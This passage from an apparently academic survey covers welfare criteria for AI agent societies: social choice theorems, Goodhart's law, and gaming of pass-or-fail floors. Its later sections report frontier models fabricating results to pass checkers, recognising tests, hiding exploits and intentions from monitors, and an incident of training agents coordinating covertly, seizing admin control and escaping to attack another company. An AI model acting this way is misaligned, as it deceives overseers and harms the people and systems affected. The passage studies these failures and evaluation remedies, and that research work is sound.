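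Adding a third run can also change how a score ranks two others. This happens when the program rescales each measure by the best and worst results in the batch. Suppose it scores runs on the sum of the agents' results and the result of the worst-off agent, with equal weights. If the batch contains only A and B, and each is best on one measure and worst on the other, both score 1. Adding run C can change the range used for rescaling, so that A still scores 1 but B scores 1.09, although neither run has changed. Fixed scales, such as those based on each measure's theoretical maximum, prevent this.

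According to Hall and colleagues, if a designer rules out both faults and also requires that tiny measurement errors never flip a ranking, some continuous function of the members' individual results represents the whole ranking, provided there are at least three outcomes. A floor violates the requirement about tiny errors, because 6.99 fails and 7 passes. In the fishery, that jump reflects a real threshold, because starvation is just as abrupt.

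### Arrow's theorem

None of this says which function to choose, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that one natural way of choosing fails. Suppose the group's ranking may depend only on how each member ranks the outcomes. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives a compact version of the conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking whatever the members' rankings are.
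- Unanimity: if every member ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how the members rank those two.

With at least two members and at least three outcomes, any rule that meets these conditions and always gives a complete, consistent ranking has a dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

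Majority voting shows the difficulty. Three agents compare three outcomes, and each wants as many fish as possible for itself.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Outcome Y | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Outcome Z | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Two of the three agents prefer X to Z, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer Y to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

In all three outcomes, one agent has 30 fish, one has 20 and one has 10. Any rule that uses these numbers instead of the rankings and treats the agents alike will rate the outcomes as equally good, so the circle disappears. This illustrates Amartya Sen's 1970 diagnosis that Arrow's result depends on how little information the rule may use.

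Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds if we know how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another but can't compare welfare between agents. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain why in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. To compare two outcomes, the rule uses two numbers per agent. If each agent's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, we can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order by changing the zero and unit. The rule can therefore use only the order, which is the information Arrow's theorem already assumes.

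We can therefore describe each rule by the changes of scale that leave its rankings unchanged. If $f_i$ is the change applied to agent $i$'s number, the rule must rank $(f_1(u_1), \dots, f_n(u_n))$ and $(f_1(v_1), \dots, f_n(v_n))$ in the same order as $u$ and $v$. A rule that allows a wider range of $f_i$ requires weaker assumptions about the scales of the agents' numbers.

| Rule | Changes of scale that never affect the ranking | What the designer must be able to compare |
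|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adding a different constant for each agent, multiplying everyone by the same number | Gains and losses of different agents |
| Worst-off agent | Any increasing change that is the same for everyone | Levels of different agents |
| Product (positive numbers only) | Multiplying each agent by its own positive number | Percentage changes, from a meaningful zero for each agent |
| Floor | Any increasing change that leaves each agent's floor in place | Which side of its own floor each agent is on |

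Equal numbers of fish may not mean equal welfare for different agents. Suppose the first agent in runs A, B and C uses a much larger model, so it needs ten units to get the benefit the others get from one. Dividing its savings by ten makes the sums 41, 49 and 35, which changes the order from C, B, A to B, A, C. The worst-off rule now gives B, C, A, while the product still gives B, A, C. Runs A and B now fail the floor along with C, because the first agent needs 70 units and has only 10 in A and 40 in B.

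Blackorby and Bossert set out a result for groups of at least three, where a designer can compare both levels and differences of welfare. Suppose a rule uses only this information, treats members alike, responds to every gain, isn't strongly biased towards inequality, and ignores members whom a choice doesn't affect. Then it either ranks outcomes by total welfare (except perhaps in ties) or is leximin, which compares the worst-off members, then the next worst-off, and so on.

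There are rules in between if the size of a difference has an absolute meaning. One family is

$$W_\gamma(u) = -\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i},$$

where a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to agents with little. With $\gamma = 0.01$ the runs rank C, B, A, as with the sum. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the order is B, A, C, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is A, B, C. One number chosen by the designer thus produces all three rankings in the first table.

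The assumptions a designer may make depend on the case. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which concerns households that must cut their solar output when the grid is full, argues that it is hard to justify treating units of benefit as comparable between households without detailed calibration. The data collected also limit which welfare functions a designer can optimise. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a designer who asks each person to compare only one pair of AI responses can't optimise for welfare functions that favour equality, but two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions.

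### What a floor assumes

A floor depends only on whether each agent is at or above its own line. Applying it doesn't require judging whether an agent with 40 units is better off than one with 20, or whether one agent's loss outweighs another's gain. It does assume that being below the line means the same thing for everyone. This is an empirical claim in the fishery, where the rules determine who starves, but a moral claim for the owners' 2 units a round.

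*A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) studies whether a similarly small amount of information offers a way around Arrow's theorem. In this case, the rule uses each member's own ranking and a line that separates good situations from bad ones. The paper finds new but limited escape routes from the theorem.

Pass-or-fail floors give a complete ranking with no dictator if we treat "pass" as better than "fail" and all passes as equal. But this ranking violates unanimity, because raising everyone in run A from 10 units to 11 doesn't change the verdict.

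A complete ranking of the runs that pass could repair this, but it needs more comparisons between agents than floors provide. When every agent is above its floor in every run, the floors don't distinguish between the runs, and the only information left is each agent's own ranking of them. Arrow's theorem then applies to those runs in full.

Floors can instead avoid the theorem by leaving some runs unranked. One run is then better than another if it passes and the other fails, or if both have the same verdict and every agent prefers it. These two clauses can't conflict, because if everyone is better off than in a run that passes, everyone is above the floor. The resulting order is consistent, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator. It ranks B above C even though the richest agent disagrees. It leaves A and B unranked, because two agents prefer A, two prefer B and one is indifferent.

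### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational group has to use a sum. His theorem concerns lotteries, meaning choices whose results are uncertain. It assumes that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum:

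$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i + b.$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double the scale on which we measure one agent's utility and halve that agent's weight, the weighted sum stays the same, so we still need another basis for comparing utility between agents. Sen also objected that these utilities describe choices under risk and may not measure how well anyone's life is going.

Harsanyi's assumptions are relevant to agent societies because language models make the outcome of every run random. Suppose that in one society all five agents survive in 80% of runs and all five die in the rest. In a second society of five, exactly one agent dies in every run, and each agent is equally likely to be the one who dies. Each agent has an 80% chance of survival in both societies, so if the agents care only about their own survival, they are indifferent between the two. By Harsanyi's assumption,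 the two societies are then equally good.

The first society meets the strict survival condition in 80% of runs, and the second never does. Anyone who treats that pass rate as a measure of how good a society is must therefore reject Harsanyi's assumption. One good reason to reject it comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who noted in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply picking one, even though the sum is the same either way. But the pass rate isn't obviously right here either, since many people would prefer the society that never wipes itself out. Reporting the average number of survivors beside the pass rate lets readers compare the societies on both measures.

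### How often welfare functions disagree

Runs A, B and C exaggerate the problem, because they were built to disagree. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, offer a less pessimistic example. They wrote 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, in which two players each choose between two actions. With payoffs $r$ and $c$, and $\underline{r}$ and $\underline{c}$ for the lowest each player can get, they compared

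$$W_u = r + c, \qquad W_m = \min\{r, c\}, \qquad W_n = (r - \underline{r})(c - \underline{c}).$$

These are the sum, the worst-off rule and a version of the product. All three identify the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios.

The exceptions all come from Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does. Suppose both players get 5 if they both give way, one gets 8 and the other 2 if only one does, and each gets −10 if they crash. The sum is 10 whether one or both give way. Both giving way scores higher on the worst-off rule, by 5 to 2, and on the product of the players' gains over −10, by 225 to 216. Since Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios, the rules disagree in about four in ten Chicken scenarios.

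The high agreement is largely due to the kind of game. In four of the six types, some coordinated outcome is better for both players than any failure to coordinate, so every sensible rule favours coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs always make mutual cooperation best by a wide margin. Cobben and colleagues checked this by redrawing the payoffs 1,000 times while keeping their order and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the advantage of cooperation. The outcome with the highest total payoff changed in 67% of draws in Chicken and never changed in the other games.

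Across 15 models, the players reached the best outcome in only 61% of cases. Their main result is therefore fairly safe from disputes about welfare functions, because waste of this kind is bad by any rule. The fishery involves problems of both waste and division. Emptying the lake in round 1 is worse for all five agents than sharing it for 12 rounds, so condemning it doesn't require a theory of justice. But the rules differ on how to divide 50 units a round among the agents.

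### Adding and removing agents

All the rules so far compare groups of the same size. An operator who can start and stop agents also has to decide how many there should be, and familiar rules have strange implications for that decision.

If the sum counts every fish, a full lake yields 50 units a round however many agents share it. If it counts only what each agent has beyond the 7 units it needs, the total is 43 for one agent, 15 for five and 1 for seven. The choice of zero doesn't affect the sum's ranking when the number of agents is fixed, but it determines how the sum ranks populations of different sizes.

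Deleting an agent with less than the average raises the average. Run B has an average of 17 units. Deleting its poorest agent raises this to 19.5, and if the operator keeps deleting the poorest, the run ends with one agent and an average of 40. Counting the agents at or above their floor instead favours larger populations, ranking seven agents with barely enough above five with 10 units each. A rule that only forbids agents from being below the floor is met even by a lake with no agents.

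Derek Parfit identified the general problem behind these cases. Ranking populations by adding up welfare implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking of populations can avoid every conclusion of this kind. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents several of these results for designers of AI systems, and the simplest can be put in terms of agents.

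Let welfare be 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the agent, and start with five agents at 100.

1. Raise the five to 101 and add 495 agents at 1. Everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this isn't worse.
2. Give all 500 agents a welfare of 2. The total is the same and the inequality has gone, so this is at least as good.
3. Raise all 500 to 3. Everyone gains equally, so this is better.
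4. But five agents with excellent lives are at least as good as any number whose lives are barely worth living.

By the first three steps, 500 agents at 3 are better than five at 100. By the fourth, they aren't. Somebody who wants a consistent ranking has to give up one of four plausible principles. (Arrhenius's principle about inequality promises only that some number of newcomers will do, and 495 is chosen here to keep the totals equal.)

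Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of these sacrifices into a system that makes important decisions, given how much people disagree. He prefers to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. The system must then leave at least two of the principles uncertain, because if only one comparison in the circle were open, the others would determine it. This is the same remedy as with Arrow's theorem, and it has the same drawback. A system that can't rank its options still has to do something, and Eckersley considers none of the obvious choices ideal, such as asking a human, choosing at random or doing nothing.

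The survival condition already follows this approach. It protects the founders and any newcomers, which rules out improving the figures by deleting agents or replacing them with copies. It does not determine whether a society of seven is better than a society of five. If the agents have no welfare, the number doesn't matter morally for the agents' sake, and the operator can choose whichever number best serves the people the agents work for. If they do have welfare, creating thousands of them to raise total welfare would be controversial under any formula.

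### When the conditions conflict

Sometimes a group can't meet all its conditions, such as keeping every member alive and keeping a shared resource above its floor. In the earlier example, the lake holds 60 units and the five agents have no savings. With two rounds left, if everyone eats, the stock ends at 30, well below the floor of 70. If one agent goes without and starves, the other four take 28 units a round, and the stock ends at 72.

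If a run must meet both the survival and stock conditions, it fails in either case, and the agents have no reason to prefer one failure to the other. Putting survival first keeps all five agents alive to the end of the run, while putting the stock first loses one of them. A weighted score has to equate one agent's survival with an amount of fish, here 42 units.

The run as a whole should still fail, because a group that began with a full lake could have avoided this choice. The order of priority matters for deciding what to do after the damage is done.

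When no policy could have met the conditions, even if followed from the start, the requirement should drop to the best attainable result, as the survival condition does under scarcity. For societies under the Overseer, the best attainable result is two survivors out of six.

Another approach is to minimise the breach of the floor, but a designer then has to choose how to measure it. Suppose the floor is 7 units. One group has an agent with 2 units and four with 7, and a second group has five agents with 6 each. Both groups have a combined shortfall of 5. The second group ranks higher under the worst-off rule, while the first ranks higher on a count of agents below the floor. If any agent with less than 7 units dies, the count is plainly the right measure, because one agent dies in the first group and five die in the second.

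### Who sets the floors and weights

Engineers often make these choices by default. Hall and colleagues observe that people who automate the sharing of power, road space and similar resources increasingly have to decide what society wants, and mostly follow industry habit. Ruan argues that weights and floors are not technical facts and need constitutional, democratic, professional and community-specific justification.

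That seems right for most of them, but the floors differ. The 7 units an agent needs is a fact about the fishery that anyone can look up. The owners should have a say in the 2 units a round they are to receive. Someone has to speak for the herons, which can't take part. Letting the agents vote is risky while prompts shape their votes, as they did in Rehm's test of expulsion laws, because whoever writes the prompts would control the standard.

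Voting on the standard can run into Arrow's theorem again, but it doesn't always. If three owners each favour a different one of the three welfare functions in the first table, majority votes between the runs rank them B, A, C, with no cycle. With other owners and other runs, the votes might produce a cycle.

A designer can also make the result depend less on this choice. If one society is at least as good as another on every measure and better on some, no weights are needed. If the floors are enough to rank the two, the designer has to defend only the floors. When the result depends on weights, the designer can publish the weight at which the ranking flips. For runs B and C, it is 20 units per starving agent, a figure people can have an opinion about without knowing anything about welfare functions.

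## What happens when agents or designers optimise for the criteria

A condition can describe societies well until somebody starts working to meet it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in British monetary policy in 1975, and wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call the measure a proxy because it stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

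### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and the fishery can illustrate each of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus a random error, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a designer has 100 designs for the fishery, and in each of them all five agents survive in 80% of runs. If the designer tests each design five times, all the agents will survive every run in about 33 designs, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A designer who adopts one of these 33 for its perfect record will still see all five agents survive in only about 80% of later runs.

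*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a search for high values of a measure reaches conditions where its usual relationship to the goal breaks down. Among societies that catch 35 to 50 units a round from a full lake, a bigger catch means more savings and doesn't harm the lake. But someone looking for the society with the biggest catch will soon find one that takes more than 50 units, and above that level a bigger catch means an earlier collapse.

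*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without changing what normally produces it. If nobody interferes, 70 fish in the lake after the last round show that the agents held back. An operator can make the run pass by adding 40 fish just before the check, but this doesn't make the agents any less greedy.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In the fishery, suppose the operator pays 5 fish to any agent that saves a neighbour from starving. A and B can agree that B will stop fishing, A will feed it, and they will split the reward.

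All four kinds of Goodhart effect can affect pass-or-fail floors. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model itself uses a threshold, where someone accepts every state whose proxy value is at least $c$. Floors help most with the extremal kind, because a floor of 35 units gives nobody a reason to look for catches above 50.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since choosing a design that scored well by luck changes nothing inside the society. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional kind the easiest to overcome, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores accordingly.

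But the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores go with worse results. For example, if one run in a thousand has a logging bug that multiplies the recorded catch by 100, the buggy runs will rank highest. This stronger effect concerns quantities that people maximise. A floor would also pass the buggy runs, but it wouldn't rank them first.

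### Formal results and whether they cover floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and a robot whose score depends on only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. They assume that the score is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature it covers. Under these assumptions, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored feature, and get a higher score.

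In a single round of the fishery, if the designer cares about both the catch and leaving fish for the herons but scores only the catch, the top-scoring agents leave no fish.

The lowest possible value may still be tolerable. A second theorem describes when it isn't. Let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the feasible states and $U$ the person's utility, and suppose that for every level $u$ the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \;\text{ and }\; U(s) \ge u\}$$

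is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Then optimisation eventually pushes utility down to any level you care to name, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Diminishing returns to every feature, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition on the set.

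Neither theorem covers a pass-or-fail floor by itself, because a floor can give the same verdict for 7 fish as for 12 and so is not strictly increasing. But agents that have to respect floors usually maximise something else, such as profit, and the theorems apply to that. In the model, an enforced floor raises the lowest possible value of a feature. A company that has to leave 60 fish for the herons will leave exactly 60. The floor therefore limits the damage to the feature it covers, but it doesn't protect features the designer forgot.

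Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy cannot mislead at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

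When the available policies include every random mixture of actions, or even just all the slight variations on one policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but finding one takes care. For example, if a robot cleans three rooms of equal value, a proxy that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

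This result does cover floors. Skalse and colleagues give an example of a hackable pair in which the true reward is a smooth hump and the proxy is a step. The owners' floor of 2 units a round in the fishery is also a step. Suppose one society gives every owner exactly 2 units a round in every run, and another gives every owner 3 units a round in 90% of runs and 1.9 in the rest. The first has the higher pass rate, 100% against 90%, but its owners receive less on average, 2 units a round against 2.89.

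When a designer is choosing from a finite list of designs that each pass or fail, the definition means that the floor is unhackable if no failing design is better than a passing one. The five agents who take 7 fish each forever pass, but a lively society that loses a member in a rescue fails. The floor is therefore hackable for anyone who prefers the second society.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, since a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee that compares only two policies, the one that scores highest on the proxy and a trusted reference. A fishery designer could similarly check each new design against one that people already trust.

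The most extreme claim of this kind is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out an argument for it:

1. People can't specify their values perfectly.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Humans depend on those surroundings.
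4. A powerful enough AI can get around any restrictions.

They take no position on whether the claim is true. They conclude that it may be very hard to test, because an informative model would need, among other things, a world whose parts an agent can take apart and an outcome that represents human extinction. The fishery has neither, so good behaviour there is no evidence for or against the claim.

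If the claim is true, it does cover floors. An agent whose only goal is to keep the stock above 70 can always make this a little more certain by hoarding spare fish, guarding the lake, or getting rid of anyone who might fish there. But unlimited optimisation is a large assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that in the known examples, agents that exploited flawed rewards typically did something unintended but benign.

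### Do floors resist gaming?

The case for floors is that exceeding them brings no extra reward. An agent that maximises its catch always has a reason to take another fish, while one that only has to reach 7 can stop. The same applies to designers. In the experiment with evolved constitutions, the score kept rewarding extra productivity, and communication nearly vanished. If the score had only required a certain level of productivity, cutting communication further would not have raised it once a constitution reached that level.

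The argument against optimising for the criteria is that a search that rewards only passing does not distinguish among the societies that pass, so it will tend to return whichever is easiest to find or cheapest to run. For the three conditions, that is probably a dull society of five one-line programs that take 7 fish each, which an operator who pays for every token has a reason to prefer. Worse societies also pass, such as the town whose residents robbed and attacked one another for 15 days without a death.

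Each side is right about some situations. Floors work well against excess when it is easy to pass honestly, but they do little to stop someone who finds an easier way to pass, and each of the conditions has such shortcuts.

**Gaming survival by changing who counts as a member.** Keeping every founder in the denominator closes the removal loophole, but agents and designers can still manipulate the list of members. Suppose agent A starts temporary helpers each round, takes their whole catch and lets them starve. If the list contains only the founders, the helpers' deaths don't count. The designer could count everything that acts in the log as a member, but then a helper that finishes its job and shuts down as planned would count as a death. One solution is to make agents declare a lifespan for each helper when they start it, and apply the same rule as for agents that age. Designers can also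 game this condition before the run begins by replacing the five agents with one agent that acts under five names.

**Non-depletion: using a stock that nobody measures.** Suppose there is a pond beside the lake that the program doesn't track. The agents take 35 units a round from the lake, which stays full, and sell fish from the pond until it is empty. An accounting check can expose this. In every round,

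$$\text{fish eaten} + \text{fish sold} + \text{increase in savings} = \text{fish taken from the lake}.$$

If the left side totals 50 but only 35 were taken from the lake, the other 15 came from somewhere else. This check works for fish, energy and credits, but not for trust or the quality of a shared memory, which agents can degrade without any transfer that would appear in the accounts.

**Gain through ruin by acting through others.** Agent A can pay C to steal B's food, or tell B that the lake is closed. Kovarik and colleagues count acting through others as one of the main ways around a restriction. Counterfactual replay can still detect it, since B lives if the program removes A's payment or message. But the program then needs a default for every kind of action, including messages, whereas a default for catches was enough when agents could only fish. It should also count what A's owner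 receives, because A could direct the gains there instead. In a large society, if the program has only enough compute to test single agents and pairs, it will miss any ruin that could have been prevented only if three or more agents had acted differently.

Agents can meet all three conditions by delaying harm until after the final check. Checking the stock after round 12 detects whether agents used it up at the end, but not whether they made promises that will cause harm later. In round 11, for example, A could give B 5 fish in return for a promise never to fish after round 12. Every condition holds at the end of round 12, but B starves soon afterwards if it keeps its promise. A program should therefore treat unsettled promises as part of the final state.

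Agents may delay harm even when they aren't trying to beat a test. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents whose activity ends when their resources run out. Anything that happens after that point doesn't affect the agent, but it can still harm the person the agent works for. For instance, an assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave has no further consequences to consider, but a disruptive answer may go on harming the user. In the fishery, an agent that is certain to starve next round loses nothing by emptying the lake now.

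### How much pressure each use creates

If researchers only measure finished runs and nobody changes anything in response, neither agents nor designers are optimising for the criteria, so even crude criteria can be informative. The remaining risk is that researchers try several versions of a criterion and report the one that gives the most flattering result.

Selecting among designs adds more pressure, which grows with the number of designs. Suppose one design in a hundred passes only because of a loophole. A designer who considers 10 designs has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one that does. With 100 designs the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. Whether the designer then picks a loophole design depends on how it compares with the others, but loophole designs have an advantage when meeting the criteria without a loophole is demanding. A search that repeatedly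 rewrites the best designs adds further pressure, because it can build on any loophole it finds.

Training on the result is the most dangerous use because it makes whatever led to a pass more likely. A loophole that agents find once in many thousands of runs can then become regular behaviour, and the model may carry it into other settings. It therefore seems sensible to use the three conditions freely for measurement, cautiously for selection, and for training only with some of the remedies discussed below.

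### Evidence from frontier models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) assumed that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. Models can now do this, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Most of the evidence comes from software tasks, which are often scored by whether the work passes a set of tests, so it bears directly on pass-or-fail criteria.

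In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The checker tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. It passed every automated check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

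Exploit rates in Thaman's tests ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning (training by reward) afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This fits the idea that training on results is the riskiest use of outcome criteria, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive, and warns against pooling such rates across tests or inferring from them that larger models cheat more.

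The behaviour is also common in other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems, within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task and made it unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

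Cheating can also make a measurement nearly useless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

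Models try to cheat more often when tasks are harder. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed off the leaks in a coding environment so that no answer was available. Nearly every model still searched the project's history, its stored data and the file system for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. For agent societies, this suggests that a floor is safest when agents can meet it honestly. If a lake can feed only four agents, requiring five to survive on it without savings would encourage cheating, which is another reason to lower the requirement to the best attainable result.

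Asking models not to cheat does not reliably stop them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from a 2025 METR test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

These experiments mostly tested agents working alone, and it is unknown how well they predict the behaviour of a society trained on floors. Rogero also describes an incident involving many agents. For over two months, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages and coordinate, and later to gain administrator control. A log of their official messages would have shown none of the early coordination. When the system crashed in July 2026, OpenAI discovered the exploits, patched the vulnerabilities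 and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

### Models that recognise tests

A society can also meet the criteria because its agents know they are being tested. Piatti and colleagues published GovSim in 2024, so newer models may recognise its lake of 100 fish, where the stock doubles each round, and know that restraint is the expected answer. Their behaviour in that test might then be a poor guide to how they would share a real computing budget.

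There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Rogero describes an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In some runs the model worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may also moderate their performance during evaluations.

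Models' statements about being tested are hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them just as often but mention it less.

### Remedies

**Withholding the criteria.** Agents can't aim at a floor they don't know about, and they often guess wrong. The news site Forkast reports that in one Apollo test, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the evaluation. But secrecy works only if agents can't get at the criteria. METR caught the same model hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. Thaman found that simple precautions, such as keeping the grader's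 files out of the agents' reach, cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without lowering task success.

People can't inspect or dispute criteria that are withheld, and being open to inspection and dispute is one advantage of computable criteria. A reasonable compromise is to publish the form of each condition and withhold details such as which rounds the program will replay. Even then, the hidden checks become less reliable with repeated use, because a designer who keeps rejecting designs that fail them is in effect selecting for whatever passes.

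**Varying the horizon.** If agents don't know which round is the last, they can't save the damage for the round after it. Suppose each round has a one-in-twelve chance of being the last. As long as fewer than 50 fish remain after the catch, an extra fish left in the water becomes two if there is another round, so on average it is worth

$$2 \times \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 1.83 \text{ fish}$$

to the group. A group that wants the largest total catch will therefore leave it. But an agent that cares only about itself and expects a fifth of those fish would get about 0.37, so it still does better by taking the fish now. Random endings remove the group's reason for a final feast and leave each member's reason to overfish.

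**Using several measures.** If a bad society has a 10% chance of passing each of three checks, and the checks fail independently, it passes all three once in a thousand times. If all three read the same log and an agent has falsified it, its chance of passing all three may still be 10%. Independent checks therefore need different sources of data, such as the simulator's record of the stock, the agents' accounts and a replay. Using AI models to check other AI models doesn't guarantee independence either. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it creates false confidence because the models share blind spots.

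It also helps to monitor one measure without optimising for it. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A second measure that nobody optimises may reveal such a split, but designers would lose this benefit if they added it to the score.

Criteria can serve as alarms that prompt human review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular human intervention can prevent the losses in their model. At each check-in, the person gives the robot a new score to optimise, based on the features that matter most in the current state. Every step is then an improvement, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to the time between check-ins, and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the score.

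Those provisos affect where to set an alarm. In the group that catches 51 units every round, an alarm set to go off below the floor of 70 does so in round 6, which is too late. One set at 90 goes off in round 4 and leaves people two catches in which to act.

Alarms should cover suspicious passes as well as failures. A program could flag any run in which the list of members changed, the fish accounts don't balance, or the last catch was far above the average. A person then has to read the log, because the agents' reports are unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. AISI uses an automated monitor to find suspicious cases but still reviews transcripts by hand for its published results. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of human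 checking to become the scarcest resource as agents do more work, so people will stop paying attention to alarms that go off too often.

Developers may also be tempted to train agents on the alarms. Rogero reports that when developers trained models on monitors of their written reasoning, the models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. A designer who trains a society on floors should therefore keep the alarms and at least one of the measures out of the training signal.

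## Testing the criteria: repeated runs, comparison with judges, and deployed agents

A program can evaluate a condition without error and still measure the wrong thing. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from *Emergence World* to study crime among its agents. They called a run stable if at least half of the ten agents were alive at the end, at least one vote went through on the last day, and crimes stayed within a set limit. In one setting, the software blocked every attempted crime, but one of the three runs still failed the test because agents ran out of energy. In the settings that allowed a few crimes, the unstable runs also failed for reasons other than crime. The researchers concluded that their test had measured the economy more than crime.

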